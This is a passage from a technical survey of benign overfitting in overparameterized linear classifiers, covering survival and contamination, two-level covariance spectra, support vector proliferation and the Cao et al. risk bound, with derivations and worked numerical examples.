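When the operator norm is of order 1, the output noise has standard deviation at most of order ‖w‖, and the risk bound for the two-cluster model becomes exp(−c·‖μ‖⁴/d).

The estimate of the length is loose because it adds up the lengths of the examples as if they all pointed the same way. They are nearly perpendicular, so their sum is shorter by a factor of about √n. A bound from 2021 takes this into account, which multiplies the exponent by n.

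Without that factor, the bound does not improve with more data. Suppose Σ = I, d = 1,000,000 and ‖μ‖² = 300. The exponent ‖μ‖⁴/d is 0.09 for any number of examples, so the bound is almost useless unless c is large. Dobriban and Wager's formula gives the averaging classifier an error rate of about 17% with 10 examples and 0.15% with 100. The maximum-margin classifier is nearly the same rule when the spectrum is flat in so many dimensions.

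Chatterji and Long also compare their exponent with that of the best classifier, which is of order ‖μ‖² for standard Gaussian noise. Their exponent is smaller by a factor of ‖μ‖²/d, and the dimension condition keeps this factor below 1/(Cn). They leave the dependence on the trace to future work. Since their assumptions fix the order of all three norms, the theorem does not show which spectra help the classifier and which harm it.

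### Survival and contamination

Muthukumar and colleagues varied the spectrum, but in a different model from the two-cluster one. They drew examples from a single Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and labelled each example by the sign of one feature, x_t. Σ therefore describes the signal as well as the noise. A large eigenvalue along x_t strengthens the signal, whereas in the two-cluster model a large eigenvalue only adds noise.

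Rescale each feature to variance 1 by writing z_j = x_j/√λ_j. A weight w_j on x_j is then a weight c_j = √λ_j·w_j on z_j. The regression version of the task is to predict z_t itself, so the correct weights are 1 on z_t and 0 on everything else. Two numbers describe how far a fitted classifier departs from this:

- Survival, SU = c_t, is how much of the true feature's weight remains.
- Contamination, CN, is the square root of the sum of c_j² over all j ≠ t. It is the standard deviation of the noise that the other features add to the output on a new example.

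The output on a new example is SU·z_t + CN·g, where g is a standard normal variable independent of z_t. From this the two errors follow exactly:

regression error = (1 − SU)² + CN²,

classification error = (1/π)·arctan(CN/SU), for SU > 0.

The second formula gives the error against the unflipped label. The classifier errs when g/z_t falls below −SU/CN. Because g and z_t are independent standard normal variables, their ratio has a Cauchy distribution, whose distribution function contains the arctangent.

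Regression is accurate only when survival (SU) is close to 1 and contamination (CN) is close to 0, but classification is accurate as long as CN is small relative to SU. With SU = 0.01 and CN = 0.001, the regression error is 0.98, barely below the error of 1 from always predicting zero, while the classification error is 3.2%.

The error also falls more slowly with a single cloud than with two clusters. When the signal in the output is three times the noise, the error is about 10% for the single cloud and 0.13% for the two clusters. This is because many examples in the single cloud have z_t close to zero, where a little contamination can flip the sign.

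### A spectrum with two levels

To see how the spectrum sets the two quantities, Muthukumar and colleagues use a covariance matrix with only two different eigenvalues. Three exponents define it:

- The dimension is d = n^p, with p > 1.
- The first k = n^r features are strong, with 0 ≤ r < 1, and the true feature is one of them.
- The strong features together hold a fraction n^(−h) of the trace, which equals d. The exponent h lies between 0 and p − r.

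Each strong eigenvalue is therefore L = n^(p−h−r), and each weak one is close to 1. Assuming that only one feature determines the label loses no generality within this family. If the signal were a combination of strong features, rotating the axes would align it with a single one without materially changing the spectrum or the minimum-norm interpolator.

A simplified problem with sines and cosines shows where the thresholds come from. The training inputs are n evenly spaced points on an interval, the features are sines and cosines of increasing frequency, and the target is cos(x). At the n training points, M = d/n − 1 of the higher-frequency cosines coincide with cos(x), up to the paper's rounding of constants. Signal processing calls them aliases. The training data cannot tell them apart from the true feature, so any interpolator only has to make the weights in this group add up to 1. Let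 c be the weight on cos(x), which is strong, and b the weight on each alias, all of which are weak. The minimum-norm interpolator minimises

c²/L + M·b² subject to c + M·b = 1.

The solution gives each feature a weight proportional to its eigenvalue, so c = L/(L + M) and b = 1/(L + M). Hence

SU = L/(L + M), CN = √M/(L + M), SU/CN = L/√M.

When d is much larger than n, M is about d/n. Regression then needs L to be much larger than d/n to preserve the signal, while classification only needs L to be much larger than √(d/n).

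Between these two values, most of the weight goes to the aliases. The weight lost to them is M·b, but their contributions at a new point are uncorrelated and largely cancel, so the noise they add has size √M·b.

Gaussian features have no exact aliases, so Muthukumar and colleagues needed a longer proof. They bounded survival and contamination from above and below using the tools of the regression theorem, and obtained the same thresholds.

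| Strong eigenvalue L | In terms of h | Regression error tends to | Classification error tends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| well above d/n | h < 1 − r | 0 | 0 |
| between √(d/n) and d/n | 1 − r < h < 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | 1 | 0 |
| well below √(d/n) | h > 1 − r + (p − 1)/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The classifier in the last column trains on labels of ±1 instead of the values z_t, which multiplies its survival by √(2/π), or about 0.80. Flipping each label with probability η also multiplies survival by 1 − 2η. Neither factor depends on n, so the thresholds don't change as long as η is a constant below 1/2.

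The effective rank tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ equals d/L, so the regression condition L ≫ d/n is the benign condition that the effective rank be much smaller than n. The other two benign conditions hold here because k is much smaller than n and d is much larger than n, so regression can fail only by losing signal. For classification, the limit on the effective rank rises from n to √(nd).

The trace does not appear in the classification condition. When L is well below d/n, the Gram matrix is close to tr(Σ) times the identity, so the minimum-norm interpolator is roughly Xᵀy/tr(Σ), a scaled copy of the averaging classifier. A larger trace therefore shrinks survival and contamination by the same factor, and the condition compares only L with the Frobenius norm of the other features divided by √n. This second quantity is the same estimation error that appears in Dobriban and Wager's limit for the averaging classifier.

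### One point in the window

This example uses p = 3/2, r = 1/2 and h = 5/8, which is halfway between the thresholds of 1/2 and 3/4. With n = 10,000 examples, there are a million dimensions and 100 strong features, each with variance 31.6. Regression would need that variance to be much more than d/n = 100, but classification only needs it to be more than √(d/n) = 10. The table uses the formulas above with M = d/n and assumes that the interpolator fits the values z_t.

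| n | d/n | L | Survival | Contamination | Regression error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10² | 31.6 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.58 | 9.8% |
| 10⁸ | 10⁴ | 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.0091 | 0.83 | 3.2% |
| 10¹² | 10⁶ | 31,600 | 0.031 | 0.00097 | 0.94 | 1.0% |

Fitting labels of ±1 instead raises the classification errors to about 14%, 4.1% and 1.3%. The errors on the two tasks do move in opposite directions as n grows, but very slowly. At this point in the window SU/CN grows like n^(1/8), so cutting the classification error tenfold takes about a hundred million times as much data, and practical sample sizes would barely approach the limit the theorem describes.

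These results are for the minimum-norm interpolator. Muthukumar and colleagues extend them to the maximum-margin classifier when d grows faster than n² and L is well below d/n^(3/2). Under these conditions, every training example is a support vector with high probability, so the two classifiers coincide. Their simulations suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. With 529 examples, 12,167 dimensions (far below n²) and 23 strong features, the two classifiers had almost the same error across the range of h.

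With noise covariance I, the covariance of the whole two-cluster data set is I + μμᵀ, and its largest eigenvalue is 1 + ‖μ‖². Substituting ‖μ‖² for L in the threshold suggests, by analogy, that classification works once ‖μ‖ is well above (d/n)^(1/4). Chatterji and Long's bound requires d^(1/4) instead, because its exponent lacks the factor n. In the earlier example with d = 1,000,000 and n = 100, (d/n)^(1/4) is 10 and d^(1/4) is 32. The signal strength ‖μ‖ was 17, between the two, and the averaging classifier was right 99.85% of the time.

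### Why a wide margin is not enough

With a flat spectrum, 32 training examples and a growing number of features, Muthukumar and colleagues saw the same mismatch between margin and risk as Montanari and colleagues. They also tried data in which every feature was a noisy copy of the same hidden number and the label was that number's sign. The margin widened there too, but the error fell.

The classical margin bound was above 1 for the noisy copies as well. Its main term is 4·‖w‖·‖X‖_F/n, where ‖X‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the data matrix. For a flat spectrum, ‖w‖ is about √(n/d) and ‖X‖_F is about √(nd), so the term is about 4 for every d, because the margin and the length of the examples grow at the same rate.

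The √(d/n) threshold separates the two cases. With noisy copies, the variance along their shared direction grows in proportion to d and soon exceeds the threshold, while with a flat spectrum the variance in every direction stays at 1, below the threshold.

### Many classes

The two-level spectrum became a standard test case. Wu and Sahai (2023), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, let the number of classes, K, grow on the order of n^t. The first K features are all strong, and an example's class is the index of the largest of them. For each class, the learner fits a minimum-norm interpolator to labels that mark which examples belong to it, then predicts the class with the highest output.

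Wu and Sahai prove that the error tends to 0 if

t < min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2·max(1, h + r)}

and to 1 if t is larger than the right-hand side. This settles a conjecture that Subramanian and colleagues had made in 2022. Rewritten without exponents, the number of classes has to be well below each of

n/k, d/n and n·L²/d.

The last of these is the square of L/√(d/n), the ratio of survival to contamination for two classes. The reason, roughly, is that each class has only about n/K training examples. The part of its labels that lines up with the true feature shrinks in proportion to 1/K, while the length of the label vector, which sets the contamination, shrinks only in proportion to 1/√K. The ratio therefore falls by a factor of √K, and it stays large only if K is well below the square of its two-class value.

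For the point worked out above, the limit is t < 1/4, or on the order of 10 classes with 10,000 examples. Two classes correspond to t = 0, where the condition reduces to the threshold that Muthukumar and colleagues found.

The limit d/n applies even when L is so large that regression succeeds. Wu and Sahai point out that, in that regime, classifiers that do not fit every label can do better than the minimum-norm interpolator. So when regression succeeds, classification with two classes also succeeds, but classification with a growing number of classes may fail.

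### Two inputs joined together

With more than two levels in the spectrum, survival and contamination can depend on different parts of it. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, show how this matters when a learner adds a second set of features, such as measurements from another sensor. They keep the Gaussian inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator and a label that depends on a single direction, but let the remaining features, which they call the nuisance, have any spectrum.

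Their criterion starts by removing the signal's eigenvalue λ_t from the spectrum. From the remaining eigenvalues one computes the cut-off index k*, the sum S of the eigenvalues beyond it and the effective rank R of that tail, as in the regression theorem. Up to constants,

SU ≈ nλ_t/(S + nλ_t), CN² ≈ k*/n + n/R.

The first expression is the alias formula with S/n in place of M, and the second is the variance from regression. Overfitting is benign if CN²/SU² tends to zero. When k* is below a certain fraction of n, this condition is also necessary.

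Two inputs that are each benign alone can be harmful together. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, the signal has variance of order 1 in both inputs. Input A has n⁴ nuisance features with variance n⁻². Input B has √n nuisance features with variance n² and another n² nuisance features with variance n⁻². The table gives the resulting orders of magnitude.

| | Input A | Input B | A and B joined |
|---|---|---|---|
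| Survival | 1/n | 1 | 1/n |
| Contamination | n^(−3/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/4) |
| Contamination / survival | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/4) | n^(3/4) |

In A, the long tail absorbs almost all of the signal, but it adds less noise than the signal that remains. In B, the strong nuisance features add noise, but the signal survives intact. When the two are joined, the tail of A shrinks the weight on the signal but barely reduces the weights on B's strong nuisance features, whose variance is far too large for the tail to absorb. In simulations with up to 15,000 examples, the risk fell towards the best achievable value for each input alone, while the risk of the joined classifier stayed about 40 percentage points above that value.

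Two inputs that each fail alone can also succeed together. In another example, the first input has a tail long enough to keep contamination low, but its signal is too weak to survive. The second has a strong signal but only a fixed multiple of n nuisance directions of comparable size, too few to spread the noise across. They succeed together because the second input's signal survives the first input's tail.

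Liu and Xia find all six possible combinations of benign and non-benign inputs and outcomes, so whether a classifier works on each input separately does not determine whether it works on the joined input. Regression is partly protected, because if two spectra both satisfy the three benign conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, so does the spectrum of the joined input, however strongly the two inputs are correlated. Input A does not satisfy these conditions, since its tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ is of order n², far above n. Input A is benign only because classification can succeed even when the signal has shrunk almost to nothing, and it can fail when another input adds noise that does not shrink with the signal.

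## How a large trace makes two classifiers the same, 2020 to 2025

Most results so far for uneven spectra concern the minimum-norm interpolator, because its formula, w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, gives explicit expressions for wᵀμ and wᵀΣw that one can bound. The maximum-margin classifier has no such formula, so Chatterji and Long analysed gradient descent instead.

Another approach is to prove that the max-margin classifier equals the minimum-norm interpolator of the labels, and then analyse the interpolator's explicit formula. Muthukumar and colleagues did this for data from a single cloud. Wang and Thrampoulidis did it for two clusters, as did Cao and colleagues. The two classifiers are equal when every training example is a support vector, a condition called support vector proliferation.

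Classical bounds on the risk are roughly the number of support vectors divided by n, so they guarantee a low risk when few examples are support vectors. Under proliferation, all n examples are support vectors, so the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

### A sign test for every example

Both weight vectors are combinations of the training examples, β₁x₁ + … + β_nx_n. In the maximum-margin classifier, each coefficient is either zero or has the same sign as the example's label. The interpolator's coefficients are the entries of

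β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y,

and they can have any sign. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, prove that every example is a support vector exactly when yᵢβᵢ > 0 for all i. In other words, every entry of (XXᵀ)⁻¹y must have the sign of its label.

To see why, write the maximum-margin problem in terms of the coefficients. It then asks for the β that maximises

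yᵀβ − ½·βᵀXXᵀβ, subject to yᵢβᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Without the constraints, the maximum is at XXᵀβ = y, which gives the interpolator. If this β satisfies the constraints, the two classifiers are equal. Conversely, if every example is a support vector, the maximum-margin classifier gives each one a margin of exactly 1, so it is the interpolator. Because the examples are linearly independent, the coefficients also agree.

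The test can fail with just two points in the plane, such as x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (2, 1), both with label +1. The interpolator is w = (1, −1), with coefficients 3 on x₁ and −1 on x₂. The maximum-margin classifier is w = (1, 0), which is shorter and gives x₂ an output of 2. The interpolator's second weight only reduces that output to 1.

Hsu and colleagues also give the test in a second form, which explains this failure. Let w₋ᵢ be the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to all the examples except i. Then yᵢβᵢ > 0 exactly when

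yᵢ·w₋ᵢᵀxᵢ < 1.

The test fails for an example if a classifier fitted to the other examples classifies it correctly with a margin of 1 or more. In the plane, fitting x₁ alone gives w = (1, 0), whose output on x₂ is 2.

### The ideal case

For two clusters, X = yμᵀ + Q, so the Gram matrix is

XXᵀ = QQᵀ + ‖μ‖²·yyᵀ + y(Qμ)ᵀ + (Qμ)yᵀ.

Suppose that the noise vectors are perpendicular to each other and to μ, and that each has squared length tr(Σ). The last two terms then vanish and

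XXᵀ = tr(Σ)·I + ‖μ‖²·yyᵀ.

Multiplying this matrix by y gives (tr(Σ) + n‖μ‖²)·y, because yᵀy = n. Hence

(XXᵀ)⁻¹y = y / (tr(Σ) + n‖μ‖²).

Every entry has the sign of its label, so every example passes the test at any signal strength. The weight vector is Xᵀy divided by a positive number, so both classifiers also make the same predictions as the averaging classifier.

### Overlaps between noise vectors

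Real noise vectors are not exactly perpendicular. The first section gave the bound that Cao and colleagues use for the resulting error,

‖QQᵀ − tr(Σ)·I‖ ≤ c·(n‖Σ‖ + √n·‖Σ‖_F).

The bound's two terms come from a standard argument. For a fixed unit vector a with n entries, aᵀQQᵀa is a sum of independent terms, one for each eigenvalue of Σ, with total mean tr(Σ). Up to constants, the sum differs from this mean by more than √t·‖Σ‖_F + t·‖Σ‖ with probability at most about e^(−t). To control the deviation for all unit vectors, we only need to control it on a grid of about 9ⁿ of them. The probability of a larger deviation at each grid point must then be exponentially small in n, so t must be of order n, which gives the bound.

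The error is small next to the trace if tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ and tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² are both much larger than n. That makes the vector (XXᵀ)⁻¹y accurate as a whole, but the test requires every single entry to have the right sign. Suppose the matrix has a relative error of ε. Since y has length √n, the error in the solution can be as long as ε√n, measured in units of one correct entry. In the worst case all of it falls on a single example and flips its sign. Ruling this out requires ε√n < 1, and so a trace that exceeds a multiple of

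n^(3/2)·‖Σ‖ + n·‖Σ‖_F.

These are the two noise conditions in the theorem of Cao and colleagues.

The second form of the test shows that this worst case is far too pessimistic. Leave out the class means for the moment. Then w₋ᵢ is roughly the sum of the other noise vectors, each multiplied by its label, divided by tr(Σ). The noise in example i is independent of w₋ᵢ, so the output on it has mean zero and a standard deviation of about √n·‖Σ‖_F/tr(Σ). The largest of n roughly normal values is about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. All n examples should therefore pass once

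tr(Σ) > √(2n ln n)·‖Σ‖_F.

For a flat spectrum this means d > 2n ln n.

### Overlaps between the noise and the signal

The noise also overlaps with μ, which adds a condition on the signal. Suppose the noise vectors are perpendicular to each other but not to μ. One can then solve XXᵀβ = y exactly, and example i passes the test if and only if

n·yᵢqᵢᵀμ < tr(Σ) + (y₁q₁ᵀμ + … + y_nq_nᵀμ).

Each overlap qᵢᵀμ has standard deviation ‖μ‖_Σ. The sum on the right is typically of size √n·‖μ‖_Σ, which is small compared with the left-hand side for the examples most at risk. Among n examples, the largest value of yᵢqᵢᵀμ is about √(2 ln n)·‖μ‖_Σ. The test therefore requires roughly

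tr(Σ) > n·√(2 ln n)·‖μ‖_Σ.

The examples that fail first are the easy ones, whose noise happens to put them far on the correct side of the boundary. The condition includes the noise along the signal direction but not the signal strength ‖μ‖, so a signal along low-noise eigenvectors can be much stronger before the two classifiers differ.

Simulations by Wang and Thrampoulidis support this form of the condition. They used 1,500 dimensions, up to 150 examples and five signal strengths. At any given n, a smaller share of the examples were support vectors when the signal was stronger. When they plotted the shares against n·√(ln 2n)·‖μ‖_Σ/tr(Σ) instead of n, the five curves nearly coincided.

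### Five years of weaker conditions

Four papers prove that all examples are support vectors with high probability if the trace is large enough. The most recent is *Classification in the high dimensional Anisotropic mixture framework* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2025). In the table, the trace must exceed a constant times the entries in both the second and third columns. The fourth column gives the dimension required for a flat spectrum. The last column applies the conditions, with all constants set to 1, to the two-level spectrum from the previous section, with n = 10,000, a million dimensions and 100 eigenvalues of 31.6. The actual trace of that spectrum is 1 million.

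| | Multiple of ‖Σ‖_F | Multiple of ‖Σ‖ | Flat spectrum: d of order | Two-level spectrum: trace needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, single cloud | √n | n ln n | n ln n | 2.9 million |
| Wang and Thrampoulidis, two Gaussian clusters | n√(ln n) | n^(3/2) ln n | n² ln n | 291 million |
| Cao and colleagues, two sub-Gaussian clusters | n | n^(3/2) | n² | 32 million |
| Minsker and colleagues, two sub-Gaussian clusters | √(n ln n) | n | n ln n | 0.32 million |

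The three results for two clusters also require the trace to exceed a constant times n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖_Σ, which agrees with the calculation above. Hsu and colleagues need no such condition because their examples come from a single cluster with mean zero. Labels may depend on the features in any way, and there are no class means whose distance could matter.

Their theorem covers cases left open by Muthukumar and colleagues, who could analyse the maximum-margin classifier only when d grows faster than n². For the two-level spectrum with top eigenvalue L, the theorem applies when d/L is well above n ln n. In the limit of large n, this condition covers the whole range of exponents h for which classification succeeds while regression fails.

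Wang and Thrampoulidis wrote that the method of Hsu and colleagues did not seem easy to extend to two clusters. Minsker and colleagues extended it by separating the signal from the noise in (XXᵀ)⁻¹y and then leaving out one example at a time. Their advance is a theorem that covers sub-Gaussian noise and uneven spectra. For a flat spectrum, it requires d to be of order n ln n, which they present as an improvement on both earlier papers about two clusters. However, Wang and Thrampoulidis already had a separate theorem for flat spectra with Gaussian noise, which requires d > 10n ln n + n − 1. With a thousand examples and constants set to 1, the condition of Cao and colleagues requires a million dimensions, and that of Minsker and colleagues requires about 6,900.

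The 2025 theorem also allows a few very large eigenvalues, which the earlier conditions rule out. To allow them, it computes the trace and the Frobenius norm using only the eigenvalues beyond the cut-off index k*. It also requires k*·ln²n to be at most a small multiple of n and makes the signal condition stricter by a factor of √(1 + k*).

### A sharp threshold at 2n ln n

Sufficient conditions do not show how large the trace has to be. Hsu and colleagues proved only that, for a flat Gaussian spectrum, some example fails the test with at least constant probability when d is of order n. This left a gap of a factor of ln n between their result and the sufficient condition.

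In *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) gave a condition under which the two classifiers differ, assuming independent, mean-zero sub-Gaussian features and labels fixed in advance. For large n, the classifiers almost certainly differ if the effective rank tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² is below a small multiple of n ln n while the other two effective ranks, tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ and ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖², are above large multiples of n. The requirement on ‖Σ‖_F²/‖Σ‖² excludes spectra in which a few directions dominate. For the remaining spectra, tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² must be at least of order n ln n for the classifiers to coincide reliably, which matches the Frobenius condition of Minsker and colleagues.

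For a flat spectrum and Gaussian data, Ardeshir and colleagues also found that the constant in the threshold is exactly 2. As n grows, the probability that every example is a support vector tends to 1 if d = (2 + ε)·n ln n and to 0 if d = (2 − ε)·n ln n, for any small fixed ε > 0. With a thousand examples, the threshold is about 13,800 dimensions. The rough calculation with the largest of n normal values gave the same threshold because the n outputs are only weakly correlated, so their maximum behaves like that of independent normal variables. The range of d in which the probability rises from 10% to 90% is at most of order n·√(ln n).

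To see whether the threshold depends on normality, they ran simulations with six feature distributions, including discrete, continuous and bounded ones and at least one that was not sub-Gaussian. For each combination of n, d and distribution, they drew 400 data sets with half of the labels positive and counted those in which every example was a support vector. The boundary looked the same for all six distributions and was close to d = 2n ln n. A statistical test detected differences between the distributions at finite n, but the data were consistent with these differences shrinking like 1/√n. The fitted curves they show are for small samples of 50 to 90 examples.

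Below the threshold, the two classifiers differ at first by very little. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon for flat Gaussian data with d/n fixed and large. The share of examples that are not support vectors is about

√(2n/(πd))·exp(−d/(2n)).

At d = 10n this is 0.17%. If we extend the formula to d = 2n ln n, the exponential equals 1/n, and the expected number of such examples falls below one. The logarithm in the threshold is therefore needed to include the very last example.

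When the spectrum is strongly uneven, many more examples fail to become support vectors. Hsu and colleagues show two fits to 32 examples with sine and cosine features. In the first, they estimated tr(Σ)²/‖Σ‖_F² at 108 and tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ at 22, and all 32 examples were support vectors. This happened even though tr(Σ)/‖Σ‖ was below n, so the sufficient conditions on the operator norm are not always necessary. In the second, the estimates were 3.2 and 2.2, only 18 examples were support vectors, and the two classifiers' fitted curves visibly differed.

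The equality also depends on measuring the length of w by its Euclidean norm. Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that if one instead minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which favours solutions with many zeros, d must grow faster than n ln n for the equality to hold. Their experiments do not rule out that d must grow exponentially in n.

### Strong signals

Because of the signal condition, the two classifiers are least likely to be equal when classification is easiest. For example, with a flat spectrum, n = 100, d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 5, every example almost certainly passes the test, and the risk is about 1.3%. With ‖μ‖ = 50, an example fails if its noise along μ is more than about two standard deviations toward the correct side. About 2 of the 100 examples fail, so the two classifiers differ. The averaging classifier would still almost never err, because its signal is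 49 times the noise in its output.

Wang and Thrampoulidis saw the same pattern in simulations with 50 examples and a growing number of dimensions d. For the strongest signal, the error fell to zero very quickly while the share of support vectors rose slowly. For the weakest signal, the error fell slowly while the share of support vectors rose very quickly. The two classifiers had almost the same error throughout, with the maximum-margin classifier slightly ahead at small d. In these experiments, therefore, predictions were no worse when the two classifiers differed.

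Large separation does stop the proofs, because the formula no longer describes the maximum-margin classifier. Minsker and colleagues expect the classifier to do well in this case but note that proving it requires a different technique. In *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) list the range where ‖μ‖_Σ is much larger than tr(Σ)/(n·√(ln n)) as left open by earlier work, even when every label is correct. They cover it with a geometric argument that does not need the two classifiers to be equal.

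## The 2021 risk bound and what each norm does in it

When the trace is large enough, the maximum-margin classifier equals the minimum-norm interpolator, whose formula leads to a bound on the risk. Cao and colleagues derived this bound in 2021 for two sub-Gaussian clusters and a general covariance matrix. A short calculation with idealised noise gives almost the same result, so it comes first.

### The answer in a few lines

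Suppose the noise vectors in the training set are perpendicular to each other and to μ, and all have the same length. Both classifiers then point in the direction of Xᵀy. Since X = yμᵀ + Q and yᵀy = n,

Xᵀy = nμ + Qᵀy.

Every example contributes one copy of μ, so the signal grows in proportion to n. The noise vectors are added with random signs and partly cancel, so the length of their sum, Qᵀy, grows only in proportion to √n.

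Now put w = nμ + Qᵀy into the risk formula, which needs wᵀμ and wᵀΣw. The overlap between Qᵀy and μ is typically of size √n·‖μ‖_Σ, which is small next to n‖μ‖² in the cases of interest, so wᵀμ is about n‖μ‖². The vector Qᵀy has covariance nΣ, so the expected value of (Qᵀy)ᵀΣ(Qᵀy) is n·tr(Σ²), or n‖Σ‖_F². The cross term between nμ and Qᵀy averages to zero. Hence

(wᵀμ)² / wᵀΣw ≈ n²‖μ‖⁴ / (n²‖μ‖_Σ² + n‖Σ‖_F²) = n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F²).

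This quantity is the square of Dobriban and Wager's limit for the averaging classifier. For Gaussian noise, the risk is about Φ of minus the quantity's square root.

Dividing the numerator and denominator by n leaves ‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F²/n in the denominator. More training data reduces only the second term, the error in estimating the signal direction. The two terms are equal at n = ‖Σ‖_F²/‖μ‖_Σ², and well beyond that point more data hardly helps. With a flat spectrum in a million dimensions and ‖μ‖ = 20, the terms are equal at 2,500 examples.

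### The theorem

Cao and colleagues assume that every label is correct and that, for a large enough constant C,

tr(Σ) ≥ C·max{n^(3/2)·‖Σ‖, n·‖Σ‖_F, n·√(ln n)·‖μ‖_Σ},

‖μ‖² ≥ C·‖μ‖_Σ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/n over the training data, the maximum-margin classifier satisfies

risk ≤ exp(−C′·n‖μ‖⁴ / (n‖μ‖_Σ² + ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖²)).

The exponent is the idealised ratio with n‖Σ‖² added to the denominator. The constants C and C′ depend only on how heavy the tails of the noise are. The paper does not give their values, so the theorem gives the order of the exponent but not a numerical guarantee. The same bound applies to the classifier that logistic regression converges to.

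The trace conditions make the two classifiers equal. The condition on μ requires the ratio ‖μ‖²/‖μ‖_Σ to be at least C. This ratio is the signal-to-noise ratio of a classifier that points at the class centre. The condition rules out little of interest, because the exponent is at most C′ times the square of the ratio, and a small ratio would make the bound useless anyway.

### How the proof works

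The proof starts from the general bound for sub-Gaussian noise, in which the exponent is a constant times (wᵀμ)²/wᵀΣw. As in the sign test for support vectors, write β = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y for the coefficients of the interpolator. Then

w = Xᵀβ = (yᵀβ)·μ + Qᵀβ.

The weight vector is therefore a multiple of μ plus a combination of noise vectors. A sum of two vectors has a squared length of at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, and the same is true when Σ weights the directions. So wᵀΣw ≤ 2(I₂ + I₃), and it is enough to bound I₁/(I₂ + I₃) from below, where

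I₁ = (wᵀμ)²,

I₂ = (yᵀβ)²·‖μ‖_Σ²,

I₃ = (Qᵀβ)ᵀΣ(Qᵀβ).

The difficulty lies in β, because the Gram matrix XXᵀ mixes signal and noise. It differs from the noise matrix QQᵀ only by a matrix of rank two, though, and the Woodbury identity gives the inverse of such a sum. Simplifying a formula of Wang and Thrampoulidis, Cao and colleagues obtain

β = (1/D)·(QQᵀ)⁻¹·((1 + h)·y − s·Qμ),

with the numbers

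s = yᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹y,

h = yᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹Qμ,

t = μᵀQᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹Qμ,

D = s·(‖μ‖² − t) + (1 + h)².

Here t is the squared length of the part of μ that lies in the span of the noise vectors. It cannot exceed ‖μ‖², so D is positive. When the noise is perfectly perpendicular, h and t are zero and s = n/tr(Σ), so D = 1 + n‖μ‖²/tr(Σ). This gives the β found earlier for the ideal case.

D depends on the signal, the noise and the labels all at once, but the proof never has to estimate it. Since β carries a factor 1/D, each of I₁, I₂ and I₃ carries 1/D², which cancels in the ratio. The inverse of QQᵀ contributes a second common factor, about 1/tr(Σ)². With H = 1/(D·tr(Σ))², the three bounds are

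I₁ ≥ c·H·n²‖μ‖⁴,

I₂ ≤ c′·H·n²‖μ‖_Σ²,

I₃ ≤ c′·H·(n‖Σ‖_F² + n²‖Σ‖²).

Dividing I₁ by I₂ + I₃ removes H and gives the theorem.

For I₁, the formula for β leads to

D·wᵀμ = s·(‖μ‖² − t) + h·(1 + h).

When the trace is large, s is at least n/(2·tr(Σ)), t is at most ‖μ‖²/2, and h is at most of order n‖μ‖_Σ/tr(Σ). The right-hand side is then at least n/(4·tr(Σ)) · (‖μ‖² − C‖μ‖_Σ) for some constant C, and the condition on μ keeps this positive. The bound on h comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and ignores the independence of the labels and the noise, so it is pessimistic, and h is typically smaller by a factor of √n.

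I₂ is easier, because yᵀβ is exactly s/D, and s is at most 2n/tr(Σ).

I₃ requires two concentration inequalities. One is the earlier bound on ‖QQᵀ − tr(Σ)·I‖. The other is the same statement with every eigenvalue replaced by its square, and it also holds with high probability:

‖QΣQᵀ − ‖Σ‖_F²·I‖ ≤ c·(n‖Σ‖² + √n·‖Σ²‖_F).

Here ‖Σ‖_F² is the trace of Σ², and ‖Σ‖² is its largest eigenvalue. Write a for the vector (1 + h)·y − s·Qμ. Its squared length is at most 5n, and

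I₃ = (1/D²)·aᵀ(QQᵀ)⁻¹·QΣQᵀ·(QQᵀ)⁻¹a.

Each inverse contributes a factor of about 1/tr(Σ), and the largest eigenvalue of the matrix QΣQᵀ in the middle is at most of order ‖Σ‖_F² + n‖Σ‖². Multiplying these factors by 5n gives the bound on I₃.

These steps need less than the theorem assumes. For the bounds on I₁, I₂ and I₃, the trace only has to exceed a multiple of

max{n·‖Σ‖, √n·‖Σ‖_F, n·‖μ‖_Σ}.

The paper also requires the trace to exceed a multiple of n, but rescaling the data can always achieve this without changing any prediction. The stricter conditions in the theorem only ensure that the two classifiers are equal. For the minimum-norm interpolator with a flat spectrum, the risk bound therefore holds when d is a large multiple of n, provided the limit on ‖μ‖_Σ is also met. Combined with the conditions for equality that Minsker and colleagues proved in 2025, the bound covers the maximum-margin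 classifier once d is of order n ln n, whereas the original theorem needs order n².

### Why the trace appears only in the conditions

In the ideal case the fitted weight vector is

w = (nμ + Qᵀy) / (tr(Σ) + n‖μ‖²).

The trace changes the length of w but not its direction, so it does not affect the predictions.

A large trace matters because it makes this formula accurate. Real noise vectors overlap, and the interpolator has to correct for the overlaps to fit every label exactly. If the vectors are long compared with their overlaps, the corrections are small and w stays close to the ideal direction. Increasing the trace further then brings almost no benefit.

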